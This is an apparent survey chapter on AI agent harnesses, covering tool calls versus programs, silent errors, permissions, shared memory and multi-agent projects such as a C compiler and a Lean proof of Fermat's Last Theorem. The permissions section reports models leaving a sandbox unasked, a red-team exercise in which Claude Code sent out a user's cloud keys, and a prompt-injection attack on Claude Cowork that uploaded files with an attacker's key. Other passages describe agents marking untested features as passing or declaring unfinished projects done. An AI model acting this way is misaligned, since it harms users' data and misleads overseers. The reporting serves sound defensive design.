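| Success, direct calls | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Success, programs | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Success, programs, results not described | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |
| Tokens per task, direct calls | 26,602 | 16,779 | 74,608 |
| Tokens per task, programs | 4,362 | 5,112 | 7,553 |

Programs reduced token use by 70% to 90% and clearly raised the success rate for two of the three models, but Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Without descriptions of the results, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with direct calls, probably because a model making direct calls reads one record before it decides what to do next, while a model writing a program has to know field names such as `electricity_mwh` in advance. Rai allowed only three program runs per task, so the models had few chances to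 correct a wrong guess. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the results are less general than the number of tasks suggests.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Programs matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% with JSON calls to 82.8% with programs. The other three, all older or smaller OpenAI models, did worse with programs because they often wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a line break. Programs also did better on very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when it had to make somewhere between 70 and 72 at once, but its programs made all 100 in the largest test.

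The tools in this experiment only returned their own arguments, so in a chain of calls the model had to work out the intermediate values itself. The experiment therefore measures how well models write calls in each format, but not the benefit of filtering large results before the model reads them. *E-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring that benefit. On tasks where models consistently chose to write code, allowing code sharply reduced the number of tool calls and often improved scores. Where they didn't write code, costs and scores hardly changed.

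A plain shell may be better still. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared three ways for agents to do office tasks: calling tools directly, writing programs that call a fixed set of tools, and using only a shell. The programs used fewer tokens than direct calls, with similar or slightly better results, but the shell produced better results than either at lower cost. However, a shell lets the agent run almost anything, so the paper recommends it where developers can isolate the code, and a fixed set of tools where security rules allow only approved actions.

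### Errors without an error message

The comma in company C's figures was easy to fix because it stopped the program. But removing commas could cause a worse fault. In a German report, the comma is a decimal mark, so "1,180" terawatt-hours in 2024 and "1,25" in 2025 would mean an increase of 6%. With the commas removed, the program would read 1180 and 125, print a fall of 89%, and finish with an exit code of 0, which indicates no error.

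Tool calls can go wrong in the same way. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted incorrect arguments into five kinds. The examples here are constructed, for a tool that lists a company's sites and requires a name and a year:

| Kind of error | Example | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | No year | An error message |
| Invented parameter name | `period` instead of `year` | An error message |
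| Wrong format | "last year" instead of 2024 | Usually an error message |
| Unrequested restriction | A limit of 10 sites | Ten valid records and no sign of the other 40 |
| Departure from the task | 2023 instead of 2024 | Valid records for the wrong year |

The last two are the most dangerous because the call succeeds. If the agent passes the site numbers from this list to a second tool and that tool's results to a third, every later call can be correct and the final answer can still be wrong. Xiong and colleagues found several kinds of error together in more than half of the failed cases they examined, and most kinds tended to occur alongside a departure from the task.

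Their experiment ran each of four models 600 times and damaged the inputs in 15 ways. When the researchers removed a detail from the user's request, the models often made up a value instead of obtaining the right one, and they departed from the task in 42% to 59% of runs. That rate was 1% to 20% when the researchers only changed the naming style in the tools' results. Stating the wrong data type in a tool's documentation caused format errors in 21% to 24% of runs. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are now dated. The classification of errors into five kinds is still useful, as is the advice to check arguments before a call and to write error messages that explain how to fix the problem.

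Processing data with a program can make it harder for an agent to notice errors that don't trigger an error message. An agent that reads 50 records might notice that one site is listed as using a thousand times as much power as the rest, but it is less likely to notice if it sees only the total. An easy precaution is to have the program also print the number of records and the smallest and largest values.

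A shell command can return an exit code of 0, which means success, without doing what the agent intended. For example, a command that replaces one word with another throughout a file succeeds even if the word isn't there. If an agent shortens a long test report by passing it through `tail`, which keeps only the last lines, the exit code is by default that of `tail`, so it can be 0 even when the tests failed. The agent has to read the file or the report to check the result.

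Sometimes the environment changes after the agent has looked at it. A user or another agent may edit a file that the first agent has already read, which is one reason coding teams often give each agent a separate branch. A newly installed version of a package may behave differently from the one the code was written for. Developers can keep the software on their own machines at fixed versions, but the owner of a remote MCP server can change a tool at any time, even after the user has approved it.

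### Permissions and unauthorized actions

Harmful actions can start with the user, the model or an attacker. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, though no one had told them to leave it. A user can also request a destructive command without understanding it.

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely, but required the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. Adding a sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed approval for actions that couldn't affect anything outside it. Claude Code can also approve safer actions automatically. This mode stops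 about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

A user's approval can give little protection against harmful instructions. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that look for instructions in web pages or files couldn't help, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking access to the key file or the outside address would have prevented the theft.

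Network limits can fail too. Someone outside Anthropic reported an attack on Claude Cowork that worked despite its virtual machine. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own key.

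These cases support least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that analyzes sales needs to read the database but not to change it. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Each session also gets its own limited key, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's other access.

Least privilege is easier to apply in a team, since each worker can have different limits. In the electricity example, the web worker needs the network but none of the user's private files, and the terminal that runs the coder's programs needs the files but no network. The lead agent still passes text between them, so an instruction hidden in a web page could reach the coder. If the coder followed it, the program it wrote could damage the files it is allowed to change, but couldn't send them out without a network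 connection.

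## How agents share memory, files and finished work

A long task produces more text than a context window can hold, so an agent's early work eventually drops out of the window. Agents on a team have a similar problem with each other's work, because each starts with only the text that the harness or another agent passes on. Harnesses deal with both problems by storing information outside the models, in summaries, files, code repositories and databases.

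### Compaction and progress files

The simplest remedy is compaction. When the history nears the limit, the harness has the model summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn fills a 200,000-token window in 100 turns. Replacing that history with a 5,000-token summary makes room for another 97 turns.

The summary is 2.5% as long as the history, and the model has to select what to keep before later steps show what the rest of the task requires. In the electricity example, it might keep company C's two figures but drop the note that the 2024 figure leaves out leased buildings. Later summaries can't restore the note, because the model writes each one from the previous summary. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of surviving five. The same arithmetic applies to a finding that passes through five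 agents, if each one summarizes it for the next.

The context limit can also change how a model behaves. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the end of its context window. Anthropic had the harness restart with an empty window to avoid this, but later found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need the restarts.

An agent with an empty window has to find out where the project stands. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such sessions to engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Its solution has two parts. An initializer agent runs once and turns the user's request into a set of files. In every later session, a coding agent reads the files, works on one feature, and updates the files for its successor. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026) lists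 the main ones as a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script. For a website that displays the electricity figures, an entry in the feature list and part of the progress file might look like this (both are constructed):

```
{ "feature": "Show each company's growth from 2024 to 2025",
  "test": "Open company A's page; growth reads 6.4%",
  "passes": false }

Session 7: finished the chart page; its test passes.
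Company C's 2024 figure leaves out leased buildings. Hide its growth.
Next: the download button. Run init.sh first to start the server.
```

The note about company C now reaches the next session word for word, if an agent saved it. Anthropic chose JSON for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Fode summarizes the failures that led to this design. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving broken code with no explanation. Others saw that a lot had been built and declared the project finished. Listing the features and working on one per session helps with both problems. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. The list helps less with this, because an agent can set `passes` to true without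 running the test.

Dividing the work among agents is another way to keep each window small. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a team of agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, where planners never write code and workers never plan. The planners' windows don't fill up with details of the code, and each worker can use its whole window for one narrow job. Lin suspects that large teams benefit more from this than from working in parallel. The benefit depends on workers returning short findings. A worker can save the full result in a file and report only the conclusion and the file's name, so another agent can still look up the rest.

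### Claims, branches and databases

Once several agents use the same files, they can get in each other's way. Suppose two agents read a task list at the same moment, both see that task 23 is open, and both start on it. Telling them to mark a task before starting doesn't fully solve this, because each may read the list before the other has written its mark. The harness has to make checking and claiming a single operation. In a database, it could look like this constructed command:

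```
UPDATE tasks SET status = 'claimed', owner = 'helper-417'
WHERE id = 23 AND status = 'open';
```

If two agents send the command at the same time, the database carries out one first. The second command then finds no open task with that number and reports that it changed zero rows, so the second agent can then choose another task. Locking a file during a claim has the same effect, but every other agent has to wait until the whole file is unlocked, while a database can lock a single row.

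Most teams share finished code through Git, a program that stores every version of a project's files. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate line of versions, and then merges its changes into the main branch. Git combines changes automatically if they affect different parts of a file. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what the lines should be.

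A merge without conflicts can still break the program. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. Git merges both changes, but the program no longer runs. A mismatch in units is worse because the program still runs. If one agent stores electricity use in megawatt-hours and another reads the numbers as gigawatt-hours, the results are wrong by a factor of 1,000.

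### Cognition's case against splitting the work

In his June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan of Cognition, the maker of Devin, argued against teams because of mismatches of this kind. His main example, which Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells, is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game about a bird flying between pipes. One worker makes the background and another makes the bird. Even if both do their jobs well, the result might be a photorealistic bird in a cartoon world in the style of Super Mario.

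*Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the two principles that Yan drew from such cases. The first is that agents should share their full trajectories, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", which lead to bad results when they conflict. Following the first principle doesn't prevent these conflicts. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) explains that two workers can start with everything the main agent saw and still not see each other's choices while they work in parallel, so they may use different styles or interfaces, or write the same code twice.

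Sharing everything would also take a lot of computation. If ten agents each produce 100,000 tokens and each has to read all of it, each needs a context window of a million tokens, and the team processes at least ten million. Yan concluded that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that Yan specified the year because he expected the situation to change.

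Anthropic described its multi-agent research system the same month. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, argued that the two positions were mostly compatible, although they seemed to contradict each other directly. According to the summary in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, LangChain's main point is that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Two agents can read the same page without affecting each other, but if they write parts of one program, those parts have to fit together. Anthropic also thought at the time that coding suited teams less well than research did, which supports LangChain's argument.

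In a follow-up described in eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), Cognition later narrowed its rule to allow extra agents to research or review as long as only one agent writes. Single agents can also work for longer now. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Alberti recalls that before Claude Fable 5, agents stayed on task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour. Anthropic sells the model and published this account as a customer story, but it fits Cognition's preference for a single writer, since an agent that can finish a project alone has less need to divide it.

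A single writer is harder to justify when the project is too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time. In 2026, several teams had many agents writing at once, and some of them succeeded. Conflicting decisions still caused trouble in most of these projects, so Yan's explanation of what goes wrong has held up better than his conclusion.

### A C compiler from 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler. There was no lead agent. Each agent had its own container with a copy of the shared repository. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The harness then started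 a new session in a fresh container.

Every session began with an empty context window, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files. He also made the tests print only a few lines and save the rest to a log. The log put the word ERROR and the reason on one line so that an agent could find errors by searching. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so one agent had the job of combining duplicate code.

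This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively one huge test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Better communication might have prevented the overwriting, but it wouldn't have given the other 15 agents anything to do. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs again.

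The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000. Anthropic reports that the 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation, as Willison notes in *The Claude C Compiler*. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Toward the end of the project, new features and repairs often broke parts that had worked.

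### Games from 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes a less successful project. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers compared five Claude models and measured how much of the agents' work was merged and how much they worked on the same files.

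The first measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch into the main one. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The fraction merged fell steeply for these two models as teams grew, while the newer models merged most of theirs.

The second measure, code sharing, is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over all the files an agent worked on. Files in which the agent wrote a larger share count for more. If s is an agent's share of a file, its score is:

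code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09)/1 = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each of ten files scores 0.9. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had low scores, so they seem to have avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared code.

The researchers also varied the instructions. In one version, they told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, they specified the kinds of team, such as programmers, artists and play-testers. In a third, they made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The changes made little difference, and Anthropic calls the games bad in all three versions. The games didn't run at a speed suited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

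Merging changes is therefore a poor measure of whether a team has made something good. The compiler's agents could use tests to find what to fix next, but no test could detect a confusing menu in the game. Park and colleagues similarly found that agents sharing a directory could lose their advantage over independent agents when the task had no clear measure of progress.

### Writing decisions down

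Cursor tried to deal with conflicting decisions directly. Its teams had to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual alone. Lin compared an old harness with a new one, using the same models and the same time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old team accumulated so many conflicts that Cursor paused it within two hours:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old harness | New harness |
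| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes saved to the repository in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 before the pause | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The three SQL packages show the same failure as Yan's mismatched bird, on a larger scale. Planners that didn't know about each other had each solved the same problem separately. In the new harness, planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the plan settle the same question. Agents record decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent combines them, and the references show which code has to change.

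Cursor also has a neutral agent resolve merge conflicts instead of the workers. To resolve a conflict, a worker had to understand the other agent's change, and workers tended to overwrite that change or give up their own. Workers can also flag a file that attracts too many changes, and the system then blocks further changes while another agent splits the file up. Every agent starts with a short guide in which earlier agents recorded anything unexpected they came across. The guide has a length limit, so agents have to choose what to keep.

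The new harness scored higher with every combination of models. After four hours, its teams passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite they hadn't seen, and all of them later reached 100%. Teams using the old harness passed between 11% and 77% in four hours. With Fable 5 as planner, teams on both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old harness produced 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Cursor introduced all these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much the design documents contributed.

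### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

The decisions that agents need to share are easier to state in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The formal version is far longer because it has to include steps that mathematicians skip, and because much of the mathematics Wiles relied on wasn't available in Lean.

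Anthropic's agents completed the first full formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, and the company published it in September. Their early attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose platform solved the problem. About 7% of the final proof, excluding standard generated code, comes from these early attempts.

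Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why ordinary shared files cause trouble in large Lean projects. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Teams then have to merge their changes one at a time, which holds everyone up. Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement once it is published. A proof can then rely on another theorem's statement before anyone has proved that theorem.

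Suppose an agent wants to prove theorem T and sees that it would follow from two simpler statements, A and B. It publishes A and B and submits a proof of T that uses them. Lean checks this proof right away. Two other agents can then work on A and B, or split them further, without reading each other's code. The platform records these dependencies in a graph, so an agent can look up which open statements are ready to work on instead of remembering the state of the project. Once A and B have complete proofs, the platform marks T as proved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

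Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of a team of agents working on the proof. A false statement could waste days of work, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement, and less than three hours later the team had corrected it and finished the branch of the proof that contained it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another disproved it by computing a case that the first had only argued about. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

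The last open statement was proved on the evening of August 17, the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The platform had checked each proof only against the statements it used, so two statements whose proofs relied on each other could both have passed without either being proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as one project, and two independent checking tools accepted the result. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a multi-year project to formalize the theorem at Imperial College London, congratulated Anthropic in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog.

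Keeping the proofs separate made the finished work long, repetitive and slow to build. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The agents avoided conflicts by sharing little code, much as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did in the game experiment, though here a program could confirm that the parts fit together.

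### The same theorem with a thousand

In November, Anthropic repeated the task with one lead agent and 999 helpers, this time with general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, describes it as a show of strength and not a new proof. The two runs differed in several ways:

| | August | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead, 999 helpers |
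| Model | Internal, comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | One-third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a Postgres database |
| Human direction | Occasional suggestions | None during the run |

Anthropic had first put all the agents on one machine. This setup reached its limit at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. An agent's own loop needs little computing power, since the language model runs elsewhere, but compiling Lean takes a lot. So in November, each agent had its own lightweight virtual machine with Lean and Mathlib already installed.

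Because they ran on separate machines, the agents also couldn't see each other's files. Finished proofs went into a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Its transactions, which make each claim a single operation, can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. Another reason Martin gives for choosing SQL, the language for working with such databases, is that Claude already knew it well.

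The instructions contained little about how to organize the team. The lead agent was to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from it and ask when a task was unclear. During the run, the harness sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue. Having a chief executive barely helped the game-building teams, so the hierarchy alone probably doesn't explain why this team succeeded.

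A more important difference may be what the agents received at the start. Anthropic asked them to prove the final theorem and 59 milestones. It also gave them the definitions used in these statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run. The lemmas are a tiny part of the 29,511 theorems in the earlier proof. The milestones and definitions probably saved more work, because the August team had to find a workable route and state each step correctly. Having the milestones and definitions in advance also settled many decisions on which separate agents might have disagreed.

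The November run was about nine times as fast as the August run, but the speedup doesn't measure what extra agents contribute, because the model, tools and starting material also changed. Less duplication can't explain most of the difference in length between the two proofs. Without its generated code and verbatim copies, the August proof would still have about eight million lines, roughly four times as many as the November one.

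## Why long tasks fail

An agent can be good at every step of a long task and still fail most of the time. Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If any mistake ruins the result, the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. For a 50% chance of completing 500 steps, it needs p = 0.5^(1/500), or about 99.86% per step.

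Solving for n gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | Practically zero | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this arithmetic, usually cited as bad news for agents, also means that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it lets agents complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to slow down on short tests while agents finish longer and longer tasks.

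The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step carries the same risk, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. All three assumptions are wrong for most agents, though sometimes in ways that help them.

Repairing mistakes helps agents most on long tasks. The August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained 29,511 theorems. Without repair, the agents would have needed 99.998% accuracy on each theorem to have a 50% chance of getting them all right. They could be much less accurate because the Lean proof checker rejected faulty proofs and the agents tried again.

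Errors also cluster, since an agent that lacks some skill makes mistakes wherever a task calls for it and few elsewhere. Suppose an agent is perfect on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It averages 99% per step and completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 500-step tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on every task would complete only 37% and 0.7%. Success on long tasks therefore depends on how errors are spread across tasks as well as on the average error rate.

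### Models that read their own mistakes

The risk per step can also change during a run. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The experiment measures how reliably the model itself can carry out a simple plan, although an agent with a code executor could do the task with a two-line program.

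Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

This may have happened because the history was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone does some harm. As the fraction of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for models of all sizes, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to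 continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is the most plausible way to continue a history full of them.

Asking the models to check their answers helped only partly. Removing old turns from the history worked better. So did thinking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong as when they were all correct.

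Thinking also lets a model do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the formula above, these lengths correspond to 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per number, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 handle tasks five times as long. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers.

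Current agents mostly run on thinking models, so self-conditioning in this form largely affects older models. Thinking models may still show some of it in real work, where agents have to build on their earlier results, because those in the experiment never referred back to their earlier answers.

Self-conditioning doesn't change pⁿ if the first mistake ruins the run. If the agent could still recover, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely because the agent's history contains its earlier mistakes.

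### Time horizons

Counting steps works for adding numbers, but one step of a software project can be a single command or an entire program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

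success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 50% at t = h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By that standard, finding the electricity use of ten companies is closer to ten short tasks than to one long one.

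The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reading of these results in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves with each additional horizon, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. A model that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks that take just under four hours, and on 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes.

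A constant risk of failure fits METR's data poorly for individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. A constant risk can at best describe an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Someone who knows which tasks the agent can do may therefore get much better reliability than the horizon suggests.

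The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons would be another test of Ord's idea, but it depends heavily on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because the test has few tasks that are hard enough. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

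Newer models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

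These numbers come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

### The same kind of task, made longer

Long tasks often differ from short ones in more than length. Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to control for these other differences in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with HORIZON, a benchmark released in April 2026. They lengthened short tasks, either by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip or by combining several tasks into one. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced more than 3,100 trajectories.

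Success dropped sharply in all four areas, but at different points. Web tasks collapsed after small extensions, while operating-system and database tasks held up longer. For the robot arms, the average success rates were:

| Length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

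If each second-level task were equivalent to two independent first-level tasks, GPT-5-mini should have succeeded on about 86% of them (0.926²). Its actual success rate was less than half that. One reason may be that combined tasks interfere with each other, as when a robot knocks over one object while placing another. The models also had to write the whole plan in advance, so they couldn't react to such accidents. All the percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only nine tasks per level with three attempts at each.

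The web and operating-system results have another weakness, because Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a trial run. Some of these successes will have been lucky, so part of the later drop would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

HORIZON also sorts failures into seven categories. Four occur in both short and long tasks: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions and planning errors. The other three occur mainly in long tasks. An agent may ignore an instruction that is still in its context window, lose information that no longer fits there, or keep building on an early mistake.

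Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their main breakdown groups failures by area rather than length, so it shows little about how the mix of failures changes with length. A language model assigned most of the labels. On a sample of 40 trajectories, its labels agreed well with those of one human expert (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

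### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known classification of failures in teams is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Human experts developed its 14 failure modes by reading trajectories, and a language model then helped apply them to more than 1,600 trajectories from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One. The modes fall into three groups:

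| Group | Share of failures | Most frequent modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

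In an example from the first group, a user asked ChatDev for a chess program that accepts standard chess notation, and it wrote one that required coordinates. In an example from the second group, an agent had access to the username format required for a login but didn't pass it on to its supervisor, so the login kept failing. In an example from the third group, a reviewer checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

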